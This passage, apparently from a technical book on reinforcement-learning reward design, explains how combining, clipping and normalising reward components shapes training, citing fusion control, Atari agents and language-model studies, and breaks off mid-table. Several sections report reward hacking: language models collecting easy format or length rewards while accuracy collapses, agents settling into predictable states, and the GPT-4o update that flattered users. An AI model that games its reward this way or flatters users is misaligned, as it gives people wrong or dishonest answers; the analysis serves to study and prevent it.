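Only the average gives a higher reward to components at 0.95 and 0.10 than to two components at 0.50. With the soft minimum, when one component is stuck at 0.10, raising the other from 0.35 to 1.00 lowers the reward, as the last three rows show. Raising a component lowers the reward whenever that component is more than 1/|α| (0.2 here) above the combined score. An agent that cannot improve its worst component then gets more reward by letting a good one get worse.

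When components are multiplied together, scaling one by a constant rescales the whole reward and leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the widths, rather than the weights, set the trade-offs between components. Penalties are also dangerous in a product, because a factor below 1 shrinks them. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use a method in which breaking a safety limit multiplies the reward by such a factor. If the reward at that step contains a penalty of −2 and the factor is 0.5, the violation reduces the penalty to −1. They therefore rewrite every penalty as a bounded reward that is never negative.

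The main drawback of multiplying components is that one bad component can hide progress on all the others. Cabral, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Geometric Law*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter language model that turns written descriptions of geometric figures into exact coordinates. A hard problem has about 16 constraints, such as "this line touches that circle", and software measures how far each one is from being met. One candidate reward was exp(−S/10), where S is the sum of squared errors. This equals the product of one exponential per constraint. If 15 constraints are met exactly and one is off by 10, the reward is about 0.00005. The other candidate averages exp(−error/0.1) over the constraints and gives about 0.94 in the same case.

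Among 3,893 partly correct answers, 60% scored close to zero on the product-like reward, while 97% scored between 0.1 and 0.9 on the average. Training ranks eight attempts at each problem against one another, so near-zero scores give it little basis for ranking them. The table shows the share of problems that each trained model solved exactly. The "extras" are a bonus for meeting every constraint and a penalty for degenerate figures, such as one with all its points in the same place.

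| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Average only | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Product-like only | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Exact success only | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Average with extras | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Product-like with extras | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Each of the three generated sets has 100 problems and the human-written set has 86, so the gap between 0.41 and 0.35 is only six problems. The gap between 0.41 and 0.18 is large enough to support averaging over multiplying. But training with either curve alone halved the model's success on hard problems compared with the untrained model. Cabral and colleagues attribute this to a plateau. A figure that meets 14 of 16 constraints is wrong but already earns about seven-eighths of the averaged reward, so the bonus is needed to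 give the model a reason to meet the other two.

### The plasma controller

A well-documented case of tuning ranges and curves comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained in simulation to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The network then ran on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, where it kept the plasma's boundary within an average of 0.75 cm of its target over a sequence of changing shapes.

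The reward scores each measured quantity, such as the plasma current or the position of the boundary, from 0 to 1 based on its difference from its target. If a quantity has many parts, such as the boundary's 32 target points, a non-linear formula first merges their errors. A soft minimum or geometric mean then combines the scores. The total is scaled so that a second of perfect control earns 100, or 0.01 per step. If the plasma reaches a forbidden state, the episode ends with a large negative reward. This restores the distinction between bad and catastrophic that the bounded scores lose.

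Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, studied how the curve affects accuracy. The designer names a "good" error and a "bad" one, and the score is

2 / (1 + 19^x), where x = (error − good) / (bad − good)

limited to at most 1. The score is 1 at the good error or better and 0.1 at the bad error. The original settings were 0.5 cm and 5 cm, so any boundary error under 0.5 cm earned full marks. In a simple task, which was to hold the plasma in its starting shape, the trained controllers ended with an average error of 0.57 cm, just above the point where improvement stops paying.

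They then set good to 0 and bad to 2.5 cm, and the average error fell to 0.20 cm over five training runs. The formula explains the drop, because under the original settings an error of 0.57 cm already scores 0.98, leaving at most 0.02 to gain. Under the new settings the same error scores 0.68, and cutting it to 0.20 cm raises the score to 0.88. The error in plasma current didn't get worse, so the extra precision had no visible downside in this task.

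The narrow range failed on a harder task. The controller had to form a "snowflake", a shape in which two X-points (places where the magnetic field lines cross) are close together. This time Tracey and colleagues narrowed only the range for the X-points' positions. The errors are averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the X-points.

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Boundary error (cm) |
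|---|---|---|
| Original range | 0.67 ± 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Narrow range from the start | 1.20 ± 1.10 | 4.54 |
| Original range, then narrow | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Original range, then more of the same | 0.54 ± 0.11 | 0.72 |

Agents trained with the narrow range from the start usually failed to bring the second X-point into place. An X-point 10 cm from its target scores 0.004 under the original settings and 0.00002 under the narrow ones, so the agent had almost no signal about which way to move. The soft minimum made this worse, because the X-point score dominated the total, so progress on the boundary barely changed it. In the simple task, the plasma started in the right place, so the agent never had to search.

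Training with the original range and then switching to the narrow one cut the X-point error by 57%. Some of that came from the additional training, but the error was still 47% lower than in runs that trained longer with the original range. The boundary error was slightly higher than in those runs, as expected if the narrow range raises the effective weight on X-points, but the difference is within the noise.

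Narrowing the range gradually during training worked less well. In the simple task, Tracey and colleagues reduced the bad error from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over 6 million updates, and the result, 0.49 cm, was not clearly better than with the original range. They suspect that the network that predicts future reward could not keep up with the changing scores. The learner also reused stored experience whose rewards came from earlier settings. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, a 2025 paper on a tokamak in San Diego, keeps its settings fixed, with good at 0, bad at 8 cm and α = −5. It ends the episode once the plasma is more than 16 cm from its target, where the score is about 0.006.

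Tracey and colleagues remark that, in theory, many settings should be roughly equivalent because they only stretch the reward without changing which errors score better. This is true when comparing single states on a single component. Over a whole episode, however, the curvature determines whether steady or uneven errors score higher, and with several components, the range determines how much an improvement in one is worth relative to another. Tracey and colleagues add that improving one component of plasma control mostly helps the others, since placing the X-points accurately also improves the boundary. The choice of range therefore matters less there than for the docking robot, where closing the last few centimetres competes with moving smoothly.

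## Clipping and statistical normalisation during training

Training software often rescales rewards before the learner uses them, so the learner trains on different numbers from those the designer's weights, ranges and curves produce. Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a wrapper that normalises rewards by default and caps the result. Gymnasium, a standard library of training environments, has a similar one. Dividing every reward by the same constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, but capping rewards can, and so can using a different divisor for each component or each group of attempts.

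### Reward clipping in Atari agents

DeepMind's DQN, published in 2015, learned to play dozens of Atari games with a single set of training settings. Scores differ widely between games, so the software clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. This changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already within that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but after clipping both are worth 1.

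An agent trained on clipped rewards therefore maximises how often it scores rather than how much. For the docking robot, clipping would reduce the bonus of 100 to 1 but leave the 0.975 for each step of waiting unchanged. Waiting beside the dock would still be worth 97.5, so the robot would never dock.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with a method called PopArt. It leaves the rewards alone and normalises the numbers that the network learns to predict, which are estimates of future return. It subtracts a running mean from each one and divides by a running standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back to game points, stay exactly the same. If the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays at zero, for example, it halves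 the last layer's weights. The agent still compares actions by their value in points, so the objective does not change.

"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" compares clipping with PopArt on 57 Atari games. Without either method, the typical size of a training update varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit them all. With clipping it varied by almost four, and with PopArt by less than two. PopArt scored at least as well as clipping on 32 games. The median difference was 0.4% in PopArt's favour and the mean difference was 34%, because a few games improved a great deal.

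The agents also behaved differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, which the clipped agent had valued no more than pellets. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored higher by shooting at everything that moved, while the PopArt agent went straight for the mothership, which gives many points at once but moves the game on to the next level. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. The PopArt agent therefore did not account for the long-term disadvantage of advancing, even though its reward was more accurate.

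Both methods are now mostly of historical interest. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games and reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipping and 101% without it. The same agent without PopArt reached barely 60% with clipping and close to 0% without it. Later Atari agents that didn't use clipping mostly compressed their predicted returns with a non-linear function instead, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes the success of clipping to the fact that, in many Atari games, collecting as many rewards as possible is a good strategy, whatever their size. A designer has no reason to expect this to hold for a reward with a large terminal bonus.

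### Dividing by a running standard deviation

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm commonly used for robots and games, limits how far the policy can move in one update. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) describes how standard PPO code scales rewards. The code keeps a running discounted sum, multiplying the old sum by γ and adding the latest reward, and divides each reward by the running standard deviation of that sum. It does not subtract a mean. Doing so would shift the rewards, and a constant shift can change the best policy when episodes vary in length.

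The rule scales every component of the composite reward by the same factor, so the trade-offs between them stay the same. Its benefit is faster learning. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, and that a fixed constant worked as well as the running statistic. The paper suggests that scaling brings rewards closer in size to the small initial outputs of the network that predicts returns. For language models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO behaved much the same with and without reward scaling.

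The cap that often follows the division can do more harm, because it can change which policy is best. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) uses the usual limits of −10 and 10 on the scaled reward. Suppose that early in training, while the docking robot rarely docks, the running standard deviation is 5. The bonus of 100 becomes 20 and the cap cuts it to 10, so it counts for as much as a raw bonus of 50. The reward for waiting becomes 0.195 per step, which the cap doesn't touch, and an endless wait is worth 19.5. The reward the learner receives therefore favours waiting, although docking is the best policy under the reward the designer wrote. If the standard deviation later rises above 10, the cap no longer affects the bonus.

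### Normalising each component separately

Some software normalises each component before adding them together. The weighted sum then becomes

w₁·(f₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + w₂·(f₂ − μ₂)/σ₂ + …

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each component under the current policy. Leaving out the constant part, each component is now multiplied by w/σ instead of w. This is its effective weight, and it depends on how much the component happens to vary.

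Suppose the docking robot's smoothness has a standard deviation of 0.015 and its proximity has one of 0.25. The designer's weights of 0.3 and 0.5 make one unit of smoothness worth 0.6 units of proximity. Normalisation divides each weight by the component's standard deviation, so the effective weights are 0.3/0.015 = 20 and 0.5/0.25 = 2, and one unit of smoothness is worth 10 units of proximity. As the robot learns to approach reliably, the standard deviation of proximity falls to 0.05 and its effective weight rises to 10. One unit of smoothness is then worth 2 units of proximity, although nobody has edited the reward.

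Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that normalising each reward component on its own keeps the component's natural size separate from its importance, which helps when components have different units. In a plain sum, a component's influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation, w × σ, so one that varies a lot can dominate the others. After normalisation, a component's influence depends on w alone. The designer can fix either the exchange rates between components or their influences, but not both, because σ changes as the policy learns.

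### Advantages and groups of answers

Current language-model training normalises in a more drastic way. An advantage is a measure of how much better an action turned out than the learner expected. Training makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. PPO uses a separate network to estimate what to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now common for language models, does without that network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

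(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Unlike PPO's running statistic, this divisor is different for every group, so a group whose rewards differ by 0.01 produces advantages as large as one whose rewards differ by 10.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that normalising rewards within a group of two responses preserves only their order. This can remove the effect of a penalty's size. For example, if a model earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −9 for a wrong answer, it maximises expected reward by answering only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. But when a group contains one answer and one refusal, the answer's advantage is positive if it is right and negative by the same amount if it is wrong. On average, training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being wrong is below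 50%. This threshold would be the same with a penalty of 1 or 1,000.

Larger groups keep more information but have their own distortion, which doesn't shrink steadily as groups grow. The same paper calculated where training should settle for a reward that includes a bonus for diverse answers. Dividing by the standard deviation changed the share of answers going to the best option by up to 0.19. Models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predicted shares with groups of four and eight.

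The division also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that grows as the variance of a prompt's rewards shrinks. Prompts whose answers are nearly all equally good or equally bad therefore get the least reliable updates.

### A tiny component that takes over

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a severe case of this amplification. The agents were language models carrying out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. Wang added a shaping reward for predicting the next observation, equal at each step to 0.1 times the change in the agent's prediction accuracy. Over an episode these changes mostly cancel, so the shaping reward adds at most 0.1 to the return, compared with 10 for success.

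Early in training, every attempt in a group often fails. The success reward is then the same for all of them, and apart from a small penalty for invalid actions, the only differences come from the prediction reward. Write s for an attempt's prediction score and λ for the coefficient. When the prediction reward dominates those differences, the advantage is

λ·(s − average s) / (λ × standard deviation of s)

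and λ cancels. Wang trained agents with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7, 9 and 7, with no trend across the tenfold range, and all three agents collapsed to success rates of 0% or 1%. They had learned to stay in situations they could predict almost perfectly.

All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the standard normalisation collapsed or, in one synthetic environment, stalled. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agent did as well as one with no prediction reward, which is good evidence that the division was necessary for the collapse. However, no version of the prediction reward measurably beat the baseline. The usual guarantee for potential-based shaping did not apply, because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions.

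### Normalising before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) examines how GRPO treats a composite reward. Its smallest example has two components, each worth 0 or 1, and two answers per prompt, so an answer's total can be 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the two answers advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. Against an answer that satisfies neither component, satisfying both therefore earns no more credit than satisfying one.

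Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each component within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

w₁·(r₁ − mean₁)/std₁ + … + wₙ·(rₙ − meanₙ)/stdₙ

It then normalises these sums once more over the whole training batch, so that the size of the updates doesn't grow with the number of components. Leaving that last step out, the advantages of the two answers are:

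| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.50 | ±0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±1.00 | ±1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±0.50 | ±0.71 |

Liu and colleagues also object that GRPO treats answers with equal totals alike even when they satisfy different components. In their example, two answers satisfy only one component and a third satisfies only the other. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three answers zero advantage, because their normalised scores on the two components are exact opposites and cancel, although the paper says the advantages are non-zero.

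*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to continuous rewards by proving that GRPO's advantage depends on an answer's components only through their sum. But this follows from using a weighted sum, since a designer who gives two components equal weight treats answers with equal totals as equally good. GRPO's clearer fault is that it discards the size of the differences between totals.

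The main test with a format reward in *GDPO* is tool calling, in which a language model has to call external software correctly. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four answers per prompt. They tested the models on a public benchmark and averaged the results over five runs.

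| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's lead over GRPO is consistent but modest. The 0% is more surprising, since removing the standard deviation rescued Wang's agents. The ranges of the two rewards may explain it. Correctness spans six points and format only one, so in a plain sum the format reward produces small advantages. When the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a group of four equally correct answers differs only in format, so the format reward produces full-sized advantages. This helps if the designer wants what the smaller reward encourages, such as readable output, but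 does harm if the agent can collect that reward without doing the task.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured the imbalance in *Two is better than one*. They trained a small model on mathematics without showing it the right answers, using one reward for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question and another for confidence in its own words. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward contributed 10 to 20 times as much to the update as the agreement reward. When they normalised each reward first, the contributions were similar. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems peaked at 73.0% with separate normalisation and 69.4% without. By step 280 it had fallen to 67.2% and 46.5% respectively. Each figure comes from one training run, though the gap at step 280 is large.

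Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found GDPO 2% more accurate than GRPO on average for questions about images. They also describe another problem with dividing every component by the standard deviation of the total. If one component tends to rise when another falls, the totals barely vary, so the standard deviation approaches zero and the division magnifies the remaining noise. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that training on either faithfulness to the prompt or a general preference score alone lowered the other, while training on both with GDPO raised both.

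### Rare failures get the largest scores

Separate normalisation also has the side effect of giving components that vary less a larger effective weight, w/σ, for a given w. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt, half of them correct, and 15 pass a format check. The correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.516, so correct answers score 0.97 and wrong answers −0.97. The format reward has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the 15 answers that pass score 0.25 each and the one that fails scores −3.75.

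If the one badly formatted answer is correct, its normalised scores add up to −2.78 with equal weights, while a wrong answer in the right format gets −0.72. Normalisation therefore ranks the correct answer below the wrong one, whereas the plain sum gives both a total of 1.

The most extreme score a single answer can get in a group of n is (n − 1)/√n, a limit that Wang also gives. It is 1.5 for groups of 4, 3.75 for groups of 16 and 7.9 for groups of 64. Enlarging the groups to reduce noise therefore also makes a lone failure count for more.

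The overall effect is smaller than a −3.75 penalty in every group would produce, because groups in which every answer passes give no format signal. If 1% of answers fail the check, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a failure. Whether the heavy penalty is a fault depends on the component. A badly formatted tool call is useless, so punishing it harder than a wrong one can make sense, but few designers would want to punish a slightly overlong answer that way.

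### Four failures with five components

The main contrary case is in Verma's (2026) *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training language models on small budgets. Verma's agent answered questions by searching over several turns. Its reward had five components: overlap with the reference answer, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy, and a penalty on actions. Verma normalised each component separately within the group and tried four variants. The method is also abbreviated GDPO, but Verma describes it as distinct from Liu and colleagues' method.

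None of the four variants beat the earlier version, which added the components into a single reward. The simplest variant failed. Another, with components for search strategy, was unstable and crashed. A third ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything, and the last had learned nothing after about 250 steps. Verma blames the correlations between components. An agent that searches well tends to ground its answers well and also to spend more, so the separate signals conflict and partly cancel out.

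That explanation fits the cost component, which penalises the searching that the other components reward. It doesn't fit grounding and correctness, because scores that rise together add up instead of cancelling. Dilution is at least as plausible, and Verma mentions it in the notes on two of the variants. If the five components have equal weights, correctness gets only a fifth of the total weight, however important it is.

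The evidence is also limited. The book gives no best score for the first two variants, and the third's memory failure reveals little about normalisation. The successful version also differed in having a gate, which made the reward for good behaviour depend on a correct answer, and a technique for stopping the model from becoming too sure of its wording too early. The experiments show that separate normalisation did not make this agent succeed, but they do not establish that it caused the failures. Verma accepts that the approach may work where components are independent.

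Liu and colleagues also found that normalising reward components separately did not settle which one should take priority, and they got more predictable results by rewarding short answers only when the answers were correct.

### Weights that change on purpose

If effective weights drift anyway, a designer can try to steer them. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to decide which of two answers is better by writing out a discussion among several imaginary judges. Its four rewards were for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, the efficiency of the discussion and the format. The format reward reached its limit after about 50 steps, while the others kept improving.

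The method starts from GDPO and gives each component a target score. At regular intervals, the software compares the component's average score with its target. If the average is below the target, the component's weight rises in proportion to the gap, and if it is above, the weight falls more slowly. Upper and lower limits keep any weight from dominating or shrinking to almost nothing, and a moving average smooths the changes. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks for judging models.

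| Benchmark | Weights | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | fixed | 87.45% | 89.74% |
| RewardBench | adaptive | 89.98% | 91.33% |
| RM-Bench | fixed | 83.98% | 84.98% |
| RM-Bench | adaptive | 85.64% | 87.54% |

Adaptive weights raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.6 points with both algorithms. GRPO with adaptive weights outscored GDPO with fixed weights, but only by 0.24 points on RewardBench and 0.66 on RM-Bench. With one figure per setting, that lead could easily be chance.

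The designer still has to choose the targets, which matter as much as the weights did. A component that can never reach its target keeps gaining weight until it hits the upper limit, even if the cause is an impossible task or a faulty measurement.

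## Components that pay out without success

In any weighted sum, the agent receives each reward component whether or not it earns the others, so it can collect an easy component and neglect a hard one. Normalisation and adaptive weights change how much each component counts, but the agent still receives each one independently of the others.

The docking robot can stand still, away from the dock, and earn 0.5 per step for smoothness and speed compliance, or 50 in total. Docking earns a bonus of 100, but suppose that early in training the robot moves jerkily, scoring 0.6 on smoothness and 0.5 on speed compliance. It then earns 0.28 per step, or 28 in total. It can gain another 22 by gradually learning to stand still, whereas the bonus depends on a manoeuvre it has never completed.

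A robot that has found the dock may also stop trying to dock. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q and otherwise ends the episode with no further reward. Ignoring the small rewards along the way, trying has an expected reward of 100q and standing still earns 50, so the robot tries only if it expects to succeed more than half the time.

### Giving up on hard problems

Language models face the same choice when a reward combines correctness with something easier, such as brevity. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a short answer earns w. On a given problem, the model succeeds with probability q if it reasons at length, and almost never if it guesses briefly. Reasoning earns q on average and guessing earns about w, so guessing maximises expected reward on every problem where q is below w.

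Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analysed a case where the two aims partly overlap in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In one of their examples, one way of answering is always short and is right 10% of the time, while the other is right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. With equal weights, the first earns an average reward of 1.10 and the second 1.01, so the approach that is usually wrong gets the higher reward. They prove that GRPO, in an idealised form without sampling noise, ends up with the first approach even if the model is initially more likely to use the second.

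In this example, any weight on brevity below 0.9 would make the accurate approach optimal. Harder problems need lower weights, and a training set usually mixes easy and hard problems. GRPO adds another difficulty because, when every answer in a group is wrong, only brevity separates their rewards, and normalisation cancels the weight on brevity, as it did the coefficient of Wang's prediction reward.

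### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals at once, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the models' behaviour.

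The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It combined this with changes involving memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Automated tests and a small trial with users gave good results, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its early assessment is that the changes may have been enough, in combination, to make the model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. The account does not include the weights or a comparison with a model trained without the new signal.

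Changes that are harmless separately could together make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the flattering answer scores 0.3 lower on the primary signal and 0.4 higher on each of two new signals, each with a weight of 0.5. With one new signal, the flattering answer gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so the honest answer still scores higher overall. With both, the flattering answer gains 0.4 and scores higher, although the weight on the primary signal has not changed. These numbers are invented, but they fit the company's description.

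### A search agent with a healthy training score

Verma gives a case with measurements. The search agent's first composite reward added up its five components directly:

F1 + w₁·grounding − w₂·cost − w₃·redundancy − w₄·invalid actions

F1 scores the answer's overlap with the reference from 0 to 1, and the last three terms are penalties.

At step 500, the agent's exact match on held-out questions, the share of answers identical to the reference, averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000 it had fallen to about 19.9%, while the training score was about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%. At step 1,302 the answers exceeded the length limit and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416, and Verma concluded that the reward's structure was the cause.

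The book's figures show only about one query per question at step 1,000, although its text describes an agent that searched a lot to look busy. The low count fits the formula better, because three of the four extra terms are penalties, which an agent can reduce by doing less. A single search cannot be redundant, and it incurs almost no penalty.

Early tests in this project used only about 36 questions per dataset. If these two averages come from six datasets of that size, the 6.9-point drop in exact match could be chance.

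In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded a faster and larger split between total reward and accuracy. They trained a model on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together supplied 1.883 of the total at step 40, out of a possible 2. In the full experiment with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% afterwards.

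A short, well-formatted and correct answer would have earned 3, so the policy that maximised the sum here was also the one the designers wanted. The model earned only about 2 because it learned format and length first. After that, few of its answers were correct, so it had little to learn correctness from. The two-approach example is worse because even a perfect learner would choose badly there.

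### Lowering the weight on the easy component

The obvious remedy is to give the easy component less weight. Liu and colleagues tested this in their work on GDPO, which normalises each component separately. They trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and a weighted length reward for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). In a second set of runs, it earned the length reward only if the answer was also correct.

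The table shows results on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. "Over-long" is the share of answers above 4,000 tokens. Before training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of answers were over-long.

| Length weight | Any short answer: accuracy | Any short answer: over-long | Correct short answers only: accuracy | Correct short answers only: over-long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
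| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

When every short answer earned the length reward, halving its weight from 1 to 0.5 changed little. Even at a weight of 0.25, fewer than 4% of answers exceeded the length limit, and accuracy stayed below that of the untrained model. Making the length reward conditional, at the same weight, raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% but also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

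AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.6 points amounts to between one and two problems, even with 16 answers to each. The average over five benchmarks rose less, from 68.8% to 70.4%. With GRPO instead of GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the five-benchmark average stayed at 68.3%.

Li and colleagues found that a weight that is safe for one model can fail for another. They added a deliberately faulty component that rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have one. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the faulty component, Qwen3-4B ignored the fault and solved 62% of problems within four attempts. With the same weights, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved 4%. They also tried weights between 0.1 and 0.5 for the faulty component on the smaller model, and found that a lower weight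 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

### Paying for extras only on success

The alternative is gating, in which the agent earns the secondary components only if it achieves the main goal, or in proportion to how fully it does so. The simplest version is a hard threshold, such as the one Liu and colleagues used. A secondary component counts in full if the main component reaches a set level, and otherwise counts for nothing.

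If the length reward is gated on correctness, the model earns nothing by giving up, but it may still sacrifice accuracy for brevity. With a length weight of w, a correct short answer earns 1 + w, a correct long answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model succeeds with probability p when it is brief and q when it reasons at length, brevity earns more on average only if p(1 + w) is greater than q. At w = 1, the model gains from shortening its answers as long as it keeps more than half its success rate, and at w = 0.25 it has to keep more than 80%. The results fit this, since over-long answers became more common as the weight fell, although with GDPO most of the rise came between 1.0 and 0.75.

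Li and colleagues compared a gate with other rules, using an extra reward for answers under 200 tokens. Their gated reward is

correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, a correct short one earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The table shows the share of new problems solved in at least one of four attempts, and the average answer length in tokens.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B solved | Length | Qwen3-4B solved | Length |
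|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| 1 if correct and short, otherwise 0 | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

A nine-token answer is a bare guess with no working. Training with the gate avoided this and shortened answers by 33% and 44%, but scores were 3 to 5 points lower than with training on correctness alone. In a similar programming test that added a reward for programs running in under 60 milliseconds, the smaller model's success rate was 0.096 with equal weights, 0.325 with correctness alone and 0.355 with the gate.

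The rule in the fifth row also gives nothing for a short wrong answer, yet it failed, probably because a correct long answer earns nothing either. The model therefore has no reason to keep reasoning at length, and a correct guess is one of the few ways it can earn reward. A gate needs to leave the main goal with its own reward.

The choice of which component acts as the gate also matters. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses

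0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

If every component lies between 0 and 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10, however well its steps match the reference. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) uses format as its gate instead, then gives equal weight to the task and to a set of extras such as reasoning length. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing, but a well-formatted wrong answer can earn up to half the maximum. This makes the easy component a condition for rewarding the hard one, whereas stopping the model from collecting extras without success would require the reverse.

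Designers who don't know which component to trust could run a short experiment to choose one. Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps and measured how far its writing drifted from the original model's. They then used the component that caused the least drift as the gate. In every setting they tried, that component was correctness, because the others rewarded behaviour that the original model almost never produced. They caution that low drift does not guarantee that a component matches what the designer wants.

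### A smooth gate

A hard threshold ignores near misses. Verma replaced the search agent's weighted sum with a gate that opens gradually:

reward = F1 + gate(F1) × aux, where gate(F1) = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

Here, aux is the weighted total of the four other components, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.73 at x = 1. The table compares this reward with a plain sum for an agent with good conduct (aux = 0.4) and one with bad conduct (aux = −0.4).

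| F1 | Gate | Good conduct, sum | Good conduct, gated | Bad conduct, sum | Bad conduct, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
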